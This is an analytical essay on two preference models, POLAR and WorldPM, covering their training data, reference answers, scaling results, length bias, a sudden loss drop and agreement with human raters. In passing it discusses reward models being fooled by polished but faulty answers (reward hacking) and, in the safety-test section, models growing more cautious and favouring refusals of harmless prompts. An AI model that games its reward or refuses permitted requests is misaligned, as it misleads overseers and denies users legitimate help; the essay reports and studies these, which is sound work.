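Base models, which are trained only to continue text, produced 3.56 trillion of the tokens. Chat models, which are further trained to follow instructions, produced the other 0.04 trillion in response to prompts from instruction datasets. Nearly 99% of the tokens therefore come from continuing documents, although the finished model is used to score answers to users.

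Each prefix was the first 1 to 1,024 tokens of a document from the kind of corpus that language models normally train on. A policy can write about almost anything after a very short prefix, but a long one largely determines the subject and style.

The pool of policies includes 53 base models and 53 chat models from the Llama, Qwen, Yi, ChatGLM, DeepSeek, Gemma and InternLM families. The researchers also added 78 checkpoints of InternLM3-8B-base, saved at different points in its training, so more than half of the 131 base policies are versions of the same model. If the researchers drew base policies with equal probability, about 35% of the base-model triples would compare two of these checkpoints.

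Checkpoints from widely separated stages of training may write differently, but neighbouring ones could be almost impossible to tell apart. If two policies behave identically, no scorer can get the average loss below 0.693, the value for guessing. POLAR's labels always correctly identify which policy wrote each text, but its training loss still has a noise floor because the text alone isn't always enough to identify the policy.

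The sampling settings affect how recognisable each policy is. Dou and colleagues found that a low temperature, which concentrates a model's choices on its most likely tokens, gave too little contrast between texts, while a high temperature distorted the policies' characteristic behaviour. They chose 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They also restricted each choice to the 50 most likely tokens and, within those, to the smallest set that covers 90% of the probability.

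Some policies repeated the same passage over and over. The team shortened the repetition but left signs of it, since it is part of how those policies behave. The team also trimmed the unfinished ends of outputs that never concluded. If the reference repeats itself, a candidate that does the same can be the correct match, so a high score at this stage doesn't imply that a text is good.

POLAR-7B started from an already trained InternLM2.5 language model and made one pass through the data. Training took 175 hours on 912 Nvidia H800 GPUs, or about 160,000 GPU-hours. POLAR-1.8B took 57 hours on 320 of these GPUs, or about 18,000 GPU-hours. Neither total includes generating the text, which Dou and colleagues expect to make data preparation considerably more expensive than it is for an ordinary language model. The labels are free because the team knows which model wrote each passage, but the passages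 have to be generated, while forum votes come with text that people have already written for free.

### Adding human rankings

After pre-training, the model can judge how alike two answers are, but it has had no information about which similarities people care about. Preference fine-tuning provides this through the roughly 150,000 prompts for which company staff ranked three answers. The best answer, A, serves as the reference, and the loss is

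L = −ln σ(r(p, A, B) − r(p, A, C)),

where B is the second-best answer and C the worst. Each prompt thus supplies one comparison, between B and C. An ordinary preference model could use the same ranking for three comparisons, since it could also learn that A beats B and that A beats C.

The formula is the same as in pre-training, except that B replaces the text from the matching policy. It uses the staff's ranking as a measure of closeness to the best answer, A, even though the worst answer may share more words with A than B does. For example, a copy of A with one fatal error could easily rank last. Such cases should teach the model to give less weight to shared wording and more to whatever made the staff prefer B.

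The paper gives two accounts of where these answers come from. According to the main text, all three come from the same policy, in which case B and C would differ only in quality, not in authorship. According to the appendix, the sources are mixed. Most prompts come from public preference datasets, mainly UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, that already contain two answers to each prompt. The team added a third from GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3, chosen at random. For the smaller number of prompts from real users, the team generated all three answers with models from the pre-training pool or this stronger group.

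If the appendix is accurate, authorship and quality are correlated in the fine-tuning data. The added answer comes from a stronger model, so it will often be the best of the three and become the reference. POLAR could get some of the remaining comparisons right by recognising which answer looks more like a strong model's work. That may be useful, since stronger models tend to write better answers, but it makes it harder to tell how much POLAR has learned about human judgement.

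Fine-tuning POLAR-7B took 16 GPUs about half an hour, roughly one twenty-thousandth of the GPU time for pre-training. Yet fine-tuning raises the smaller model's accuracy at predicting human preferences from 66.3% to 74.0%. InternLM, the Shanghai laboratory's language-model project, has released both sizes with and without fine-tuning. In its code repository, *POLAR*, it recommends the pre-trained versions to developers who want to fine-tune on their own preferences.

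Dou and colleagues say that using only 150,000 examples dramatically reduces POLAR's annotation costs, compared with 15.1 million labelled samples for WorldPM-72B and 40 million for Skywork-Reward-8B, another public preference model. But almost all of WorldPM's samples are forum votes, which needed no paid annotators. The 40 million figure for Skywork also conflicts with the paper's own description of that model's training data as 80,000 curated pairs, about half as many examples as POLAR used.

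### The "strawberry" example

Dou and colleagues illustrate POLAR-7B's scores with the question of how many r's are in "strawberry", which language models have often got wrong. The paper's reference answer is one short sentence saying there are 3. The team's model page, *POLAR-7B-Base* (2025), uses the same question and the same fine-tuned model, but its reference answer also spells out the word letter by letter.

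| Candidate answer | Score with the short reference | Score with the spelled-out reference |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | 0.690 | 0.055 |
| "The word 'strawberry' contains 3 'r's." | −1.341 | Not reported |
| Spells out the word, counts 3, answers 3 | −6.476 | −2.006 |
| Short sentence used as the reference in the paper | 0.690 | −6.707 |
| Spells out the word, counts 2, answers 3 | −9.289 | −7.105 |
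| Spells out the word, counts 3, answers 2 | −9.562 | −7.133 |
| Spells out the word, counts 2, answers 2 | −10.937 | −8.469 |
| "There are 2 'r's in the word 'strawberry'." | −9.523 | −10.820 |

Some numbers in the spelled-out candidates are digits in the paper but words on the model page, which may explain small differences between the columns.

With either reference, every answer that ends in 3 scores higher than every answer that ends in 2. But the way an answer is written affects its score at least as much as whether it is correct. With the short reference, the correct answer that spells out the word scores 5.1 points lower than the short correct one. Changing the spelled-out answer's result from 3 to 2 lowers its score by only another 3.1 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 5.1-point gap means a 99.4% probability that the short answer is better, although many users would prefer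 to see the letters counted.

With the longer reference, the order of the correct answers reverses. The spelled-out answer now scores −2.006, while the short sentence that scored 0.690 in the paper drops to −6.707. The short sentence is now only 0.43 points above an answer that counts three r's but concludes there are two, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.60 that the short sentence is better.

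A developer who trains a policy with terse references will therefore reward it for terse answers, even on questions where showing the working would help. A developer who wants the working shown has to include it in the references. Dou and colleagues intended this flexibility, but it also makes accidental features of the references part of the reward.

The score depends on more than shared wording, as a second example on the model page shows. The prompt asks for a witty one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*. A candidate that copies most of the reference but replaces the book's spice and sandworms with magic and wizards scores −7.71. A summary with a different joke and hardly any of the same words scores higher, at −6.92. The developers chose both examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often the score is right.

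The scores for exact copies of the reference also vary between prompts. A copy scores 0.690 or 0.055 on the strawberry question, depending on the reference, and 0.467 on the *Dune* prompt. InternLM's repository has an example about the capital of China in which the reference is "Beijing." A copy scores −0.570, and "Shanghai." scores −11.030. A true distance would be zero for any two identical texts. As with other preference models, only differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful, and for POLAR the reference must also be the same.

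### What the references cost

POLAR needs a reference for every prompt, both in fine-tuning and whenever it scores an answer, which limits where developers can use it. An ordinary preference model can pick the best of several answers to a question a user has just typed. POLAR can do this only if someone first supplies a good answer, which the system could then give to the user directly. The method is better suited to reinforcement learning, where developers know the prompts in advance and can prepare references.

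For their reinforcement-learning experiments, Dou and colleagues prepared 1.25 million prompts with references, more than eight times as many prompts as in the fine-tuning set, without using human annotators. Each reference came from one of four models chosen at random, GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3, so the target policy was in practice a mixture of them. The policy is therefore trained to imitate mistakes in the references and habits the four models share. Dou and colleagues criticise AI judges for passing on their biases to the reward, but references written by AI models can also do this.

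The researchers acknowledge that references are expensive to produce and check, and suggest two changes. Using several references for each prompt could make the reward less dependent on the details of any one of them, especially for open-ended tasks, but would cost more. Reusing references from other prompts that call for similar reasoning might lower the cost. They report that in preliminary trials, POLAR could still score correct answers higher when the reference belonged to a different question, but they give no figures.

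## On which tests does loss fall as forum-vote training grows?

WorldPM scores an answer without a reference, so researchers can test it on any collection of answer pairs where the better answer is known. Wang and colleagues used twelve such collections, none from StackExchange, to track what their models learned as they trained on more votes. Loss fell on some kinds of test but not others, and on tests with verifiable answers the result also depended on model size.

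### One pass through the data

The team trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using the same settings for all three. Each training step used about 10,000 pairs, and 1,536 steps covered all 15 million once. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, rose over the first tenth of training and then stayed at 3 × 10⁻⁶.

No pair appears twice in training, so the training loss is always measured on pairs the model hasn't yet learned from. It therefore also estimates the loss on new StackExchange pairs. For the outside tests, the team measured loss at successive points in each run, so each curve follows one model through training rather than comparing separate models trained on different amounts of data.

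This shortcut is reasonable because the learning rate is constant. Language-model developers usually lower the rate on a schedule, and a run works best when the schedule and the data end together. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 28 small models separately in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* to compare different amounts of text. In the WorldPM runs, only the results from the first 1.5 million pairs are hard to interpret, because the learning rate was still rising along with the amount of data.

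Wang and colleagues checked their learning rate and batch size on the 7B model. Learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻⁵ gave similar results, with the middle one slightly ahead. They tried batches of 2,500 to 40,000 pairs, running each for 256 steps. Each increase in batch size improved results, which the team attributes to a more accurate estimate of the loss at each step. But the run with the smallest batches trained on 640,000 pairs and the run with the largest on 10.2 million, so sixteen times as much data could explain the improvement equally well. Giving every run the same number of pairs would have separated the two effects.

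### Results by test group

The table shows how loss changed as each model trained on more votes.

| Tests | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: RM-Bench chat, OffsetBias, RewardBench Chat-Hard | Falls on all three | Falls on all three | Falls on all three |
| Objective: MBPP-Plus, HumanEvalPack, MATH, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval | Falls on none | Falls weakly on MBPP-Plus and IFEval, rises on HumanEvalPack and GPQA | Falls on all six |
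| Subjective: PPE human preference, HelpSteer2, RMB helpfulness | Levels off or rises | Levels off or rises | Levels off or rises |

The adversarial result is the most consistent. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an adversarial test. The correct answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer is identical except that it says "entanglement" instead of "superposition". An existing preference model with 8 billion parameters scored them 4.48 and 4.47, so the error barely changed the score. The model gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

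WorldPM picks the right answer in about 90% of pairs on RM-Bench chat and OffsetBias before any fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues infer that preference models rate polished but faulty answers too highly partly because they were trained on too little data. If so, training on more forum votes should make reward hacking harder.

Some of the improvement on RM-Bench's chat questions may come from answer length. In the original answers, which WorldPM's developers used, the wrong answer averages 489 tokens and the right one 423. WorldPM's models rely heavily on length early in training and less later on, so they would improve on this test even if they never learned to spot a factual error. The developers checked for this with style control, a statistical adjustment for answer length and markdown. The adjustment noticeably changed the RM-Bench chat results, but the main trends remained. Length therefore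 explains part of the performance, though probably not the whole decline in loss.

RM-Bench chat is also small, with 129 questions, so an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about five points. The downward trend is more reliable than the level at any one stage, because the models were tested on the same questions throughout.

Length is less of a problem in RM-Bench's code and maths parts, which supply the HumanEvalPack and MATH tests. For these parts, Liu and colleagues sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4o and kept one correct and one incorrect answer. The two average 664 and 658 tokens in code, and both average 720 in maths. A model therefore can't gain much on these tests by changing how much it favours long or short answers, and the code test is where the 7B model got worse while the 72B model improved.

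MBPP-Plus needs more caution because it is one of only two objective tests on which the 7B model improved. The team removed the Claude 3 Haiku answers, which probably made the test stricter. Haiku's correct answers tended to be shorter, so a model whose preference for long answers was merely weakening would have seemed to be getting better at judging code. For the other three contributing models, the correlation between length and correctness is between −0.13 and +0.05.

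On the subjective tests, no model's loss kept falling as it trained on more votes. The 1.5B model's results clearly differed from those of the 7B and 72B models, which were hard to tell apart. The team suspects that WorldPM and the judges disagree about style, among other things.

### Harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful

Results on the safety tests are less consistent. RM-Bench has 284 harmful prompts, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, where the right choice is a refusal. It also has 157 prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, where the right choice is a helpful answer.

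Loss fell and then levelled off on the harmful prompts, but it rose late in training on the harmless ones. Accuracy on most of the safety tests also declined late in training, so overconfidence alone doesn't explain the rising loss.

On RMB's harmlessness test, which also mixes both kinds of request, loss fell for the 1.5B model, levelled off for the 7B model and rose for the 72B model. This is the reverse of the pattern on the objective tests. On RewardBench's safety part, loss kept falling for the smallest model and levelled off for the two larger ones, which were already above 90% accuracy.

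Wang and colleagues interpret the late decline as growing caution. They speculate that an innocent question about weapons in a game could draw out knowledge that someone might use in real life. It is unclear why StackExchange votes would teach a model this caution. A declining preference for length could produce the same pattern, because a refusal is usually much shorter than a helpful answer. As a model stops rewarding length, it scores refusals higher relative to helpful answers on both harmful and harmless prompts, although refusing is right only for the harmful ones.

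The harmful prompts are also an easier test than they seem. GPT-4o wrote the refusals, but an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the harmful answers, so a scorer could do well by recognising the better writer. For the harmless prompts, GPT-4o wrote both answers and was told to be overcautious in one.

The WorldPM paper labels harmful and harmless prompts inconsistently. In one appendix it uses "Safety-Response" for the harmful prompts, whereas Liu and colleagues use "Should-Response" for the harmless ones. This is probably a mistake, since another appendix reports very high accuracy on the "Refuse" part and late declines elsewhere, which fits Liu and colleagues' labels.

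### Did an ability emerge at 72B?

Wang and colleagues describe the results on objective tests as emergence, meaning that an ability appears in large models but not small ones. If they're right, researchers who experiment only on small models could wrongly conclude that models learn nothing about correctness from forum votes.

Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that apparent emergence in language models can come from how tests are scored. Many tests award a point only when the whole answer is correct, which can make steady progress look like a sudden leap. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and a model gets each one right independently. With 80% accuracy per token, the whole answer is correct about 1% of the time. This rises to 12% with 90% accuracy per token and 82% with 99%.

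The objection doesn't apply directly to WorldPM, because the Bradley-Terry loss changes smoothly with the scores. It also doesn't explain every other case. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, lists modular arithmetic and French-English translation as tasks where jumps remain under continuous measures. Du and colleagues still found jumps on two sets of exam questions when they replaced accuracy with the probability a model gives to the correct choice.

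But the WorldPM claim also relies on a threshold, since it divides models into those whose loss falls with more votes and those whose loss doesn't. Suppose each doubling of the data raised the loss by 0.02 at 1.5B, left it unchanged at 7B and lowered it by 0.02 at 72B. The small model would seem to lack an ability that the large one has, even though the effect of extra data changed gradually with model size. The mixed results at 7B look more like a gradual change than a sudden one. Three sizes are too few to tell, particularly with a tenfold gap between 7B and 72B. Testing the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 would fill that gap.

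Repeated runs would also help. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained to do addition that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Their results on longer sums fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure. With one run at each size, a difference between a small and a large model could be partly luck. The risk is probably lower for WorldPM, whose models start from fixed pre-trained weights, but the WorldPM paper reports no repeats that would show how much lower. The six objective tests don't count as repeats, since they all measure the same three trained models.

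Even if the contrast is real, it has two possible explanations. A 72B model has more capacity, so it may extract subtler patterns from the votes. It had also learned more science, maths and programming before training on the votes. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and a model that can't identify the correct answer can't consistently prefer it. The votes may mainly teach a model to reward correctness, which helps only where it can already recognise a correct answer. The paper itself uses the term *eliciting* for preferences for objective knowledge.

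The 7B results fit the second explanation fairly well. IFEval tests whether an answer obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and a model can often judge this from the text alone. GPQA requires outside knowledge, and the 7B model got worse on it.

Evidence from ordinary language models also suggests that prior learning matters more than size. Du and colleagues trained models of various sizes on the same mixture of text and compared them at equal pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on twelve tests, whatever their size. On four difficult tests, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, while on the easier ones they improved from the start.

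Researchers could run a similar experiment for WorldPM by training an early and a late checkpoint of one language model on the same votes. If only the late checkpoint improved on GPQA, prior knowledge would be responsible, since both checkpoints have the same number of parameters. Until someone does this, the results support only the claim that, with these votes and settings, the 72B model improved on objective tests where the smaller models mostly did not, which is a narrower claim than emergence.

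### The sudden drop at 12.6 million pairs

In the 72B run, the training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, or roughly step 1,260 of 1,536. At the same moment, the gradients, which measure how sensitive the loss is to each weight, spiked and quickly subsided.

Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany". In their view, the spike shows that the optimiser had found a steep descent direction, and the lower loss shows that it reached a better solution. They infer that the model had learned a more general representation of preferences, which might help it judge unfamiliar material.

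Sudden learning of this kind does occur in small models. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) examines shallow networks learning simple algorithms, such as adding up the numbers in a moving window. The loss stays flat for a long time and then drops sharply. During the plateau, attention, the mechanism that selects which inputs to combine, gradually shifts towards the right inputs. The network's internal states for different tokens are also nearly parallel in this period, often with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Measurements like these could support the claim that WorldPM found a better representation, but the WorldPM team bases that claim only on the loss and the gradients.

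One rival explanation is that Adam, the optimiser the team used, became unstable. Adam divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. If the gradients stay small for a long time, the average shrinks and the steps become too large for the curvature of the loss. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calculates the threshold for the function ½θ², where θ is a single weight. With Adam's usual momentum setting of 0.9, steps become unstable when the learning rate divided by the running average exceeds 2 × (1 + 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 38. In the paper's experiments, the loss spiked each time this ratio reached about 38.

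The problem persists because the average responds slowly. In one run, the steps became unstable at epoch 782, but the average kept shrinking until epoch 845, when the gradients had grown large enough to reverse its decline. The steps then became smaller and the loss recovered.

In this standard pattern the loss surges and then returns to normal, but WorldPM's loss dropped, so the simplest form of the instability explanation doesn't fit. However, Bai and colleagues also suggest that a spike can move a model from one region of solutions to another. If that happened here, the team could be right that the model reached a better solution, even though optimiser instability caused the move.

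*COPUS* (2026), a study of how to choose batch sizes during training, traces many of its loss spikes to points where the batch size and learning rate both increased. That is unlikely to have triggered WorldPM's spike, because its batch size was fixed and its learning rate had been constant for about 1,100 steps.

The other possible explanation is the order of the data. If the last few million pairs came from forums where votes are easier to predict, the training loss would drop even if the model had not improved, and the unfamiliar material could briefly produce large gradients. Near-repeats could have a similar effect. The team used each pair only once, but one post can supply several pairs, so a late batch might contain replies the model had already seen. The paper doesn't describe how the team ordered the pairs.

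The simplest check would be to compute the loss on a fixed set of StackExchange pairs just before and just after the drop. If the loss stayed the same, the data had changed, not the model. The team kept a validation set that could be used for this, but does not mention it when discussing the drop. The smaller models' losses offer another check. If those models received the pairs in the same order, an easier stretch of data should have lowered their losses at the same point.

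Repeating the end of the WorldPM run with the pairs reshuffled would show whether the drop follows particular pairs. If the drop disappeared on some reruns and returned on others, that would point to an instability. If it returned at about the same stage whatever the order, that would greatly strengthen the explanation that the model was close to a better solution. Google's engineers used partial reruns when training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model. *COPUS* reports that after each of about 20 loss spikes, they went back roughly 100 steps and skipped the batches that had set it off.

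*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports a further check on a model that abruptly learned aspects of grammar. The researchers plotted the loss against the distance the weights had travelled instead of the number of steps. If the optimiser had merely started taking longer steps, the drop should have become gradual on this scale, but it remained abrupt.

The outside tests can't show whether the drop improved WorldPM's judgement of unfamiliar material. Only about 2.8 million training pairs remained after it, just over a quarter of a doubling on the logarithmic scale of the team's curves. Comparing the checkpoints at 10 and 15 million pairs wouldn't isolate the effect either, because the later one would also have been trained on 5 million more pairs.

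## Why does more forum-vote training not bring closer agreement with human raters?

The three subjective tests compare WorldPM's choices with those of Chatbot Arena visitors, HelpSteer2's trained annotators and, in RMB's helpfulness part, GPT-4. On all three, loss soon stopped falling or began to rise, while the same models kept getting better at spotting planted flaws. Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason, because the models gradually stop favouring long, heavily formatted answers while some raters still favour them. There is good evidence that the models lose much of their preference for length, but weaker evidence that this is why agreement stalls.

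### How closely votes and predictions follow length

The researchers measured the pull of length with the phi coefficient, which shows how closely two yes-or-no variables go together. It is 1 when they always match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are always opposite. Here one variable records which of two answers is longer, and the other records which one the voters preferred. Suppose 100 pairs divide like this:

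| | Voters preferred the first answer | Voters preferred the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| First answer is longer | 30 | 20 |
| Second answer is longer | 20 | 30 |

Phi is the product of the two matching cells minus the product of the other two, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

φ = (30 × 30 − 20 × 20) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 500 / 2,500 = 0.2.

The longer answer wins 60% of the time in this example. If it won 70% of the time, φ would be 0.4.

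Wang and colleagues calculated φ on held-out StackExchange pairs for both the voters' choices and the models' predictions. Voters somewhat favoured longer replies, and the models' predictions were skewed further towards them. The models' φ for length tended to fall with more training data and larger model size, but it stayed above the voters'. Markdown was more weakly linked than length to both the voters' choices and the models' predictions.

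The higher coefficient doesn't prove the researchers' conclusion that the models rely too much on style early on, as undertrained networks often do with features that are easy to detect. Each prediction picks one reply, however slight the model's preference. If length were the only available clue and longer replies won 60% of the time, the best strategy would be to pick the longer reply every time. The φ between length and the predictions would then be 1, compared with 0.2 between length and the votes, even though the model had made the best possible use of the clue. As it learned other clues, it would pick the shorter reply more often, and the φ for its predictions would fall. A better test of over-reliance would compare the probability the model gives to longer replies with how often they win.

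The team also split the held-out pairs by whether the winner was the longer or the shorter reply. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs with a longer winner but only 57% of those with a shorter one. Accuracy on longer winners then stayed roughly constant, while accuracy on shorter winners grew with the logarithm of the amount of training data. Even the early model wasn't simply choosing the longer reply, since that would have given 100% and 0%.

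This one improvement can account for the falling coefficient. In the example above, an early model with these accuracies would pick the longer reply in about 49 of the 60 pairs where that reply won and 17 of the 40 where it lost, or 66 of 100 in total, which gives a φ of about 0.33. If accuracy on pairs where the shorter reply won later rose to 70%, the model would pick the longer reply in about 61 pairs and φ would drop to 0.22. The researchers think the model first learns the pattern that fits most pairs, and can then reduce its loss further only by finding features that also explain the exceptions.

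Other preference models also favor longer answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that this bias may come from training data in which longer answers tend to be more comprehensive. A preference model can learn it even from data with no explicit preference for length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between score and length for a standard Bradley-Terry model trained on such data.

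A preference model can also overcorrect for favouring long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) paired wrong answers to school maths problems with correct answers that were either concise or padded. An older preference model did better when the correct answer was padded, while some of the newest did worse, which suggests that they penalise length. On StackExchange, however, WorldPM's predictions still followed length more closely than the votes did. If WorldPM undervalues length by the standards of chatbot users, the reason may be that those users care more about length than StackExchange voters do. Calculating φ for the labels in the three subjective tests would show whether this is so, but the WorldPM paper reports the voters' φ only for StackExchange.

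### Allowing for the raters' taste in style

To separate style from content, the WorldPM team adapted a method from *Does style matter?* (2024) by LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena. LMSYS normally estimates each language model's strength with a regression that predicts votes from the identities of the two competing models. To estimate the ranking without the influence of length and markdown, it added the differences between the models' answers in length and in the numbers of markdown headers, lists and bold passages.

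Each difference is divided by the total for the two answers to make it proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33. After a further normalisation, the coefficient was 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for the three markdown features. One normalised unit of extra length therefore multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.28.

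The effect of length on votes varies between groups of votes. *RSI Arena* (2026) gives newer estimates of 0.169 and 0.394 from two stages of its voting. The 95% interval for the first estimate, −0.036 to 0.370, includes zero.

Wang and colleagues replaced the models' identities with the preference model's scores. Their adjusted score gap is

R = αD + βZ,

where D is the ordinary gap between the two scores and Z contains the four style differences. The regression chooses α and β to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss on the test's own labels. Suppose the model scores a 300-token answer 0.4 below a 100-token one, so D is −0.4. Leaving aside markdown and the further normalisation, Z is 200/400 = 0.5. If the regression finds α = 1 and β = 1.2, R is 0.2, and the long answer's probability of winning rises from 0.40 to 0.55.

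Adding the style terms can't raise the loss on the labels used to fit them, because the regression could always set β to zero. We therefore look at how much the loss falls and how this changes during training. On the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels, style control lowered the loss substantially, and the reduction grew with training and model size, as one would expect if the models were moving away from a preference for longer responses that these raters still had. Controlling for length helped more than controlling for markdown, and controlling for both worked best.

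With style controlled, the 72B model did better than the 7B model, except on the GPT-4 labels, where it remained slightly behind. Style had therefore hidden some of the benefit of a larger model. But training on more votes still brought no improvement, and the researchers leave this question open. They suspect that WorldPM and the raters also disagree about things other than style.

The HelpSteer2 results are the hardest to explain by style. Style control hardly changed them, which the researchers attribute to careful annotation. Yet loss on HelpSteer2 didn't fall with more votes either, so something other than length and markdown must have kept it from falling.

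The regression leaves out other aspects of style. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the method to emojis and emotional tone, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that emotional and cultural preferences may also matter. The method can also remove too much. LMSYS points out that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and the regression may then attribute some of the explanation's benefit to length.

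### Does caring less about length reduce agreement?

Deliberate attempts to remove length bias provide some of the best evidence for Wang and colleagues' proposal that a preference model can lose agreement with its raters by relying less on length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues that covers two such methods, one of which balances the lengths in the training data. Both weakened the link between score and length, but they also made the models less accurate at predicting preferences overall. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

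Raters can be right to prefer longer answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones, and sometimes ask for a long answer. In other cases, raters seem to undervalue substance. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors.

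A decline in the model's preference for longer answers can't explain its disagreement with users in two examples of questionable Chatbot Arena votes from the WorldPM paper. In both, the model scored the longer answer higher and the user chose the shorter one. In the first, the user asked whether a + c must divide b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d, and preferred a short, invalid proof that it must. WorldPM gave that proof −1.84 and gave 0.76 to a much longer answer with a correct counterexample. In the second, the user asked for concise code and chose a short script that doesn't work, while WorldPM gave a higher score to a longer one that does. The researchers picked these examples to show mistakes by users, and two cases are too few to show which kind of disagreement is more common.

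A larger test could use the Chatbot Arena pairs described in *BiasReducer* (2026), in which people preferred the shorter answer and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much markdown. If the style account is right, then as training continues, WorldPM's loss should fall on pairs like these and rise on pairs where users chose the longer answer. The WorldPM team split StackExchange votes this way, but splitting the three subjective tests would give more direct evidence about why agreement stalled.

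### Forum voters and chatbot users

StackExchange voters may also value different things from chatbot users, who ask for wedding speeches as well as fixes to programming errors. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) finds that preferences within Chatbot Arena vary by topic. Users with computing questions care most about accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness. For arts and humanities, those four qualities come up less often than average, and engagement, creativity and humour matter more.

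A model trained on forum votes should therefore learn more about how users judge computing answers than about how they judge creative ones. The overall loss curve could be flat because loss falls on technical prompts but rises on creative ones. Plotting WorldPM's loss by topic would test this.

Raters in different preference datasets seem to have a lot in common. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares Chatbot Arena votes with two other datasets, MultiPref and PRISM, and finds that most traits of an answer affect people's choices similarly in all three. But Arena users don't appear to favour politer answers, though the others do, and their votes do little to encourage less harmful ones. The comparison doesn't include StackExchange voters, whose tastes could differ more.

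Qwen gives a more general version of this explanation on its model page. It argues that a subjective judgement averages many dimensions, and that no overall trend appears because the model improves on some and gets worse on others. HelpSteer2's annotators rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately, which allows a partial check. Loss rose for complexity and verbosity, both closely tied to length, which fits Qwen's argument.

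Averaging explains the results for the other three dimensions, helpfulness, correctness and coherence, less well. Wang and colleagues report that these results were strongly correlated. If averaging had hidden an improvement in judging correctness, the improvement should have appeared in the separate correctness ratings, but they apparently followed the same pattern as helpfulness, perhaps because annotators who liked an answer also tended to rate it as correct.

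### Unpredictable labels

Some disagreement with human raters may be impossible to remove. If two sensible people would choose differently, no model that reads only the prompt and the answers can predict both choices. *Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, traces most disagreements in human-labelled preference data to causes such as vague tasks and differing tastes in style, rather than simple noise. A model that knew who was judging might predict these labels better, but WorldPM doesn't have that information, so these disagreements add to the error it cannot remove.

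A high floor on the loss also makes progress hard to see. Suppose the best possible model could predict 70% of the votes and every pair were equally uncertain. Its loss would be 0.611. A model that was right 63% of the time, and 63% confident in each prediction, would have a loss of 0.659, only 0.048 higher. On a test with clean labels, going from 80% to 90% accuracy, with confidence to match, would cut the loss from 0.500 to 0.325.

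However, models can still improve somewhat at predicting Chatbot Arena's votes. A 7B model trained on 2 million StackExchange pairs predicted 63.1% of the votes correctly. The same language model reached 65.5% when trained instead on RLHFlow, a set of about 800,000 curated pairs that Wang and colleagues class as human preferences. Athene-70B-RM, one of the models used in the filtering experiments, reached 66.4%. So, at least for the 7B model, forum votes stopped improving accuracy before it reached the limit of what is predictable.

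Another weakness of HelpSteer2's labels is that annotators rated each answer separately on a five-point scale, and researchers then turn differences between ratings into preference pairs. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that these pairs worked comparatively poorly for training Bradley-Terry models, perhaps because people apply different standards when they rate answers one at a time.

The noise floor could explain why a loss curve flattens, but not why it rises. If a model had learned everything predictable about the labels, its loss would stay at the floor unless its preferences or confidence changed.

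### Overconfident scores

Confidence could change because the models learned from StackExchange votes how far apart to place their scores. If those gaps are too wide for chatbot answers, loss can rise while accuracy holds. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which classifiers' probabilities became less reliable on unfamiliar data, even where accuracy partly held up. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a similar result in models that predict how events turn out. Training on comparisons badly distorted their probabilities but left their ranking of situations by risk intact.

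The style-control regression is a partial test because it also fits α, which scales every score gap. The overconfident model in the earlier example is right on 75% of pairs and always gives a gap of 3. Setting α to 0.366 shrinks that gap to 1.10 and lowers the loss from 0.799 to 0.562 without changing any rankings.

Wang and colleagues refitted α even for the curves without style control, where they fixed β at zero. They note that this makes the losses lower than in their main results. Refitting should also have removed, from both sets of curves, any overconfidence that affected all pairs equally. More votes still brought no improvement, so such overconfidence may help explain why the original loss rose, but it can't fully explain why agreement stalled.

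One value of α can't correct a model that is overconfident about poems and underconfident about code. If overconfidence were the only problem, accuracy would hold steady or keep rising while the loss rose. The researchers say performance on the three tests saturates at around 3 million pairs, a fifth of the training data. That suggests the models became overconfident and also stopped getting better at predicting these raters' choices.

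### Choosing one answer out of 256

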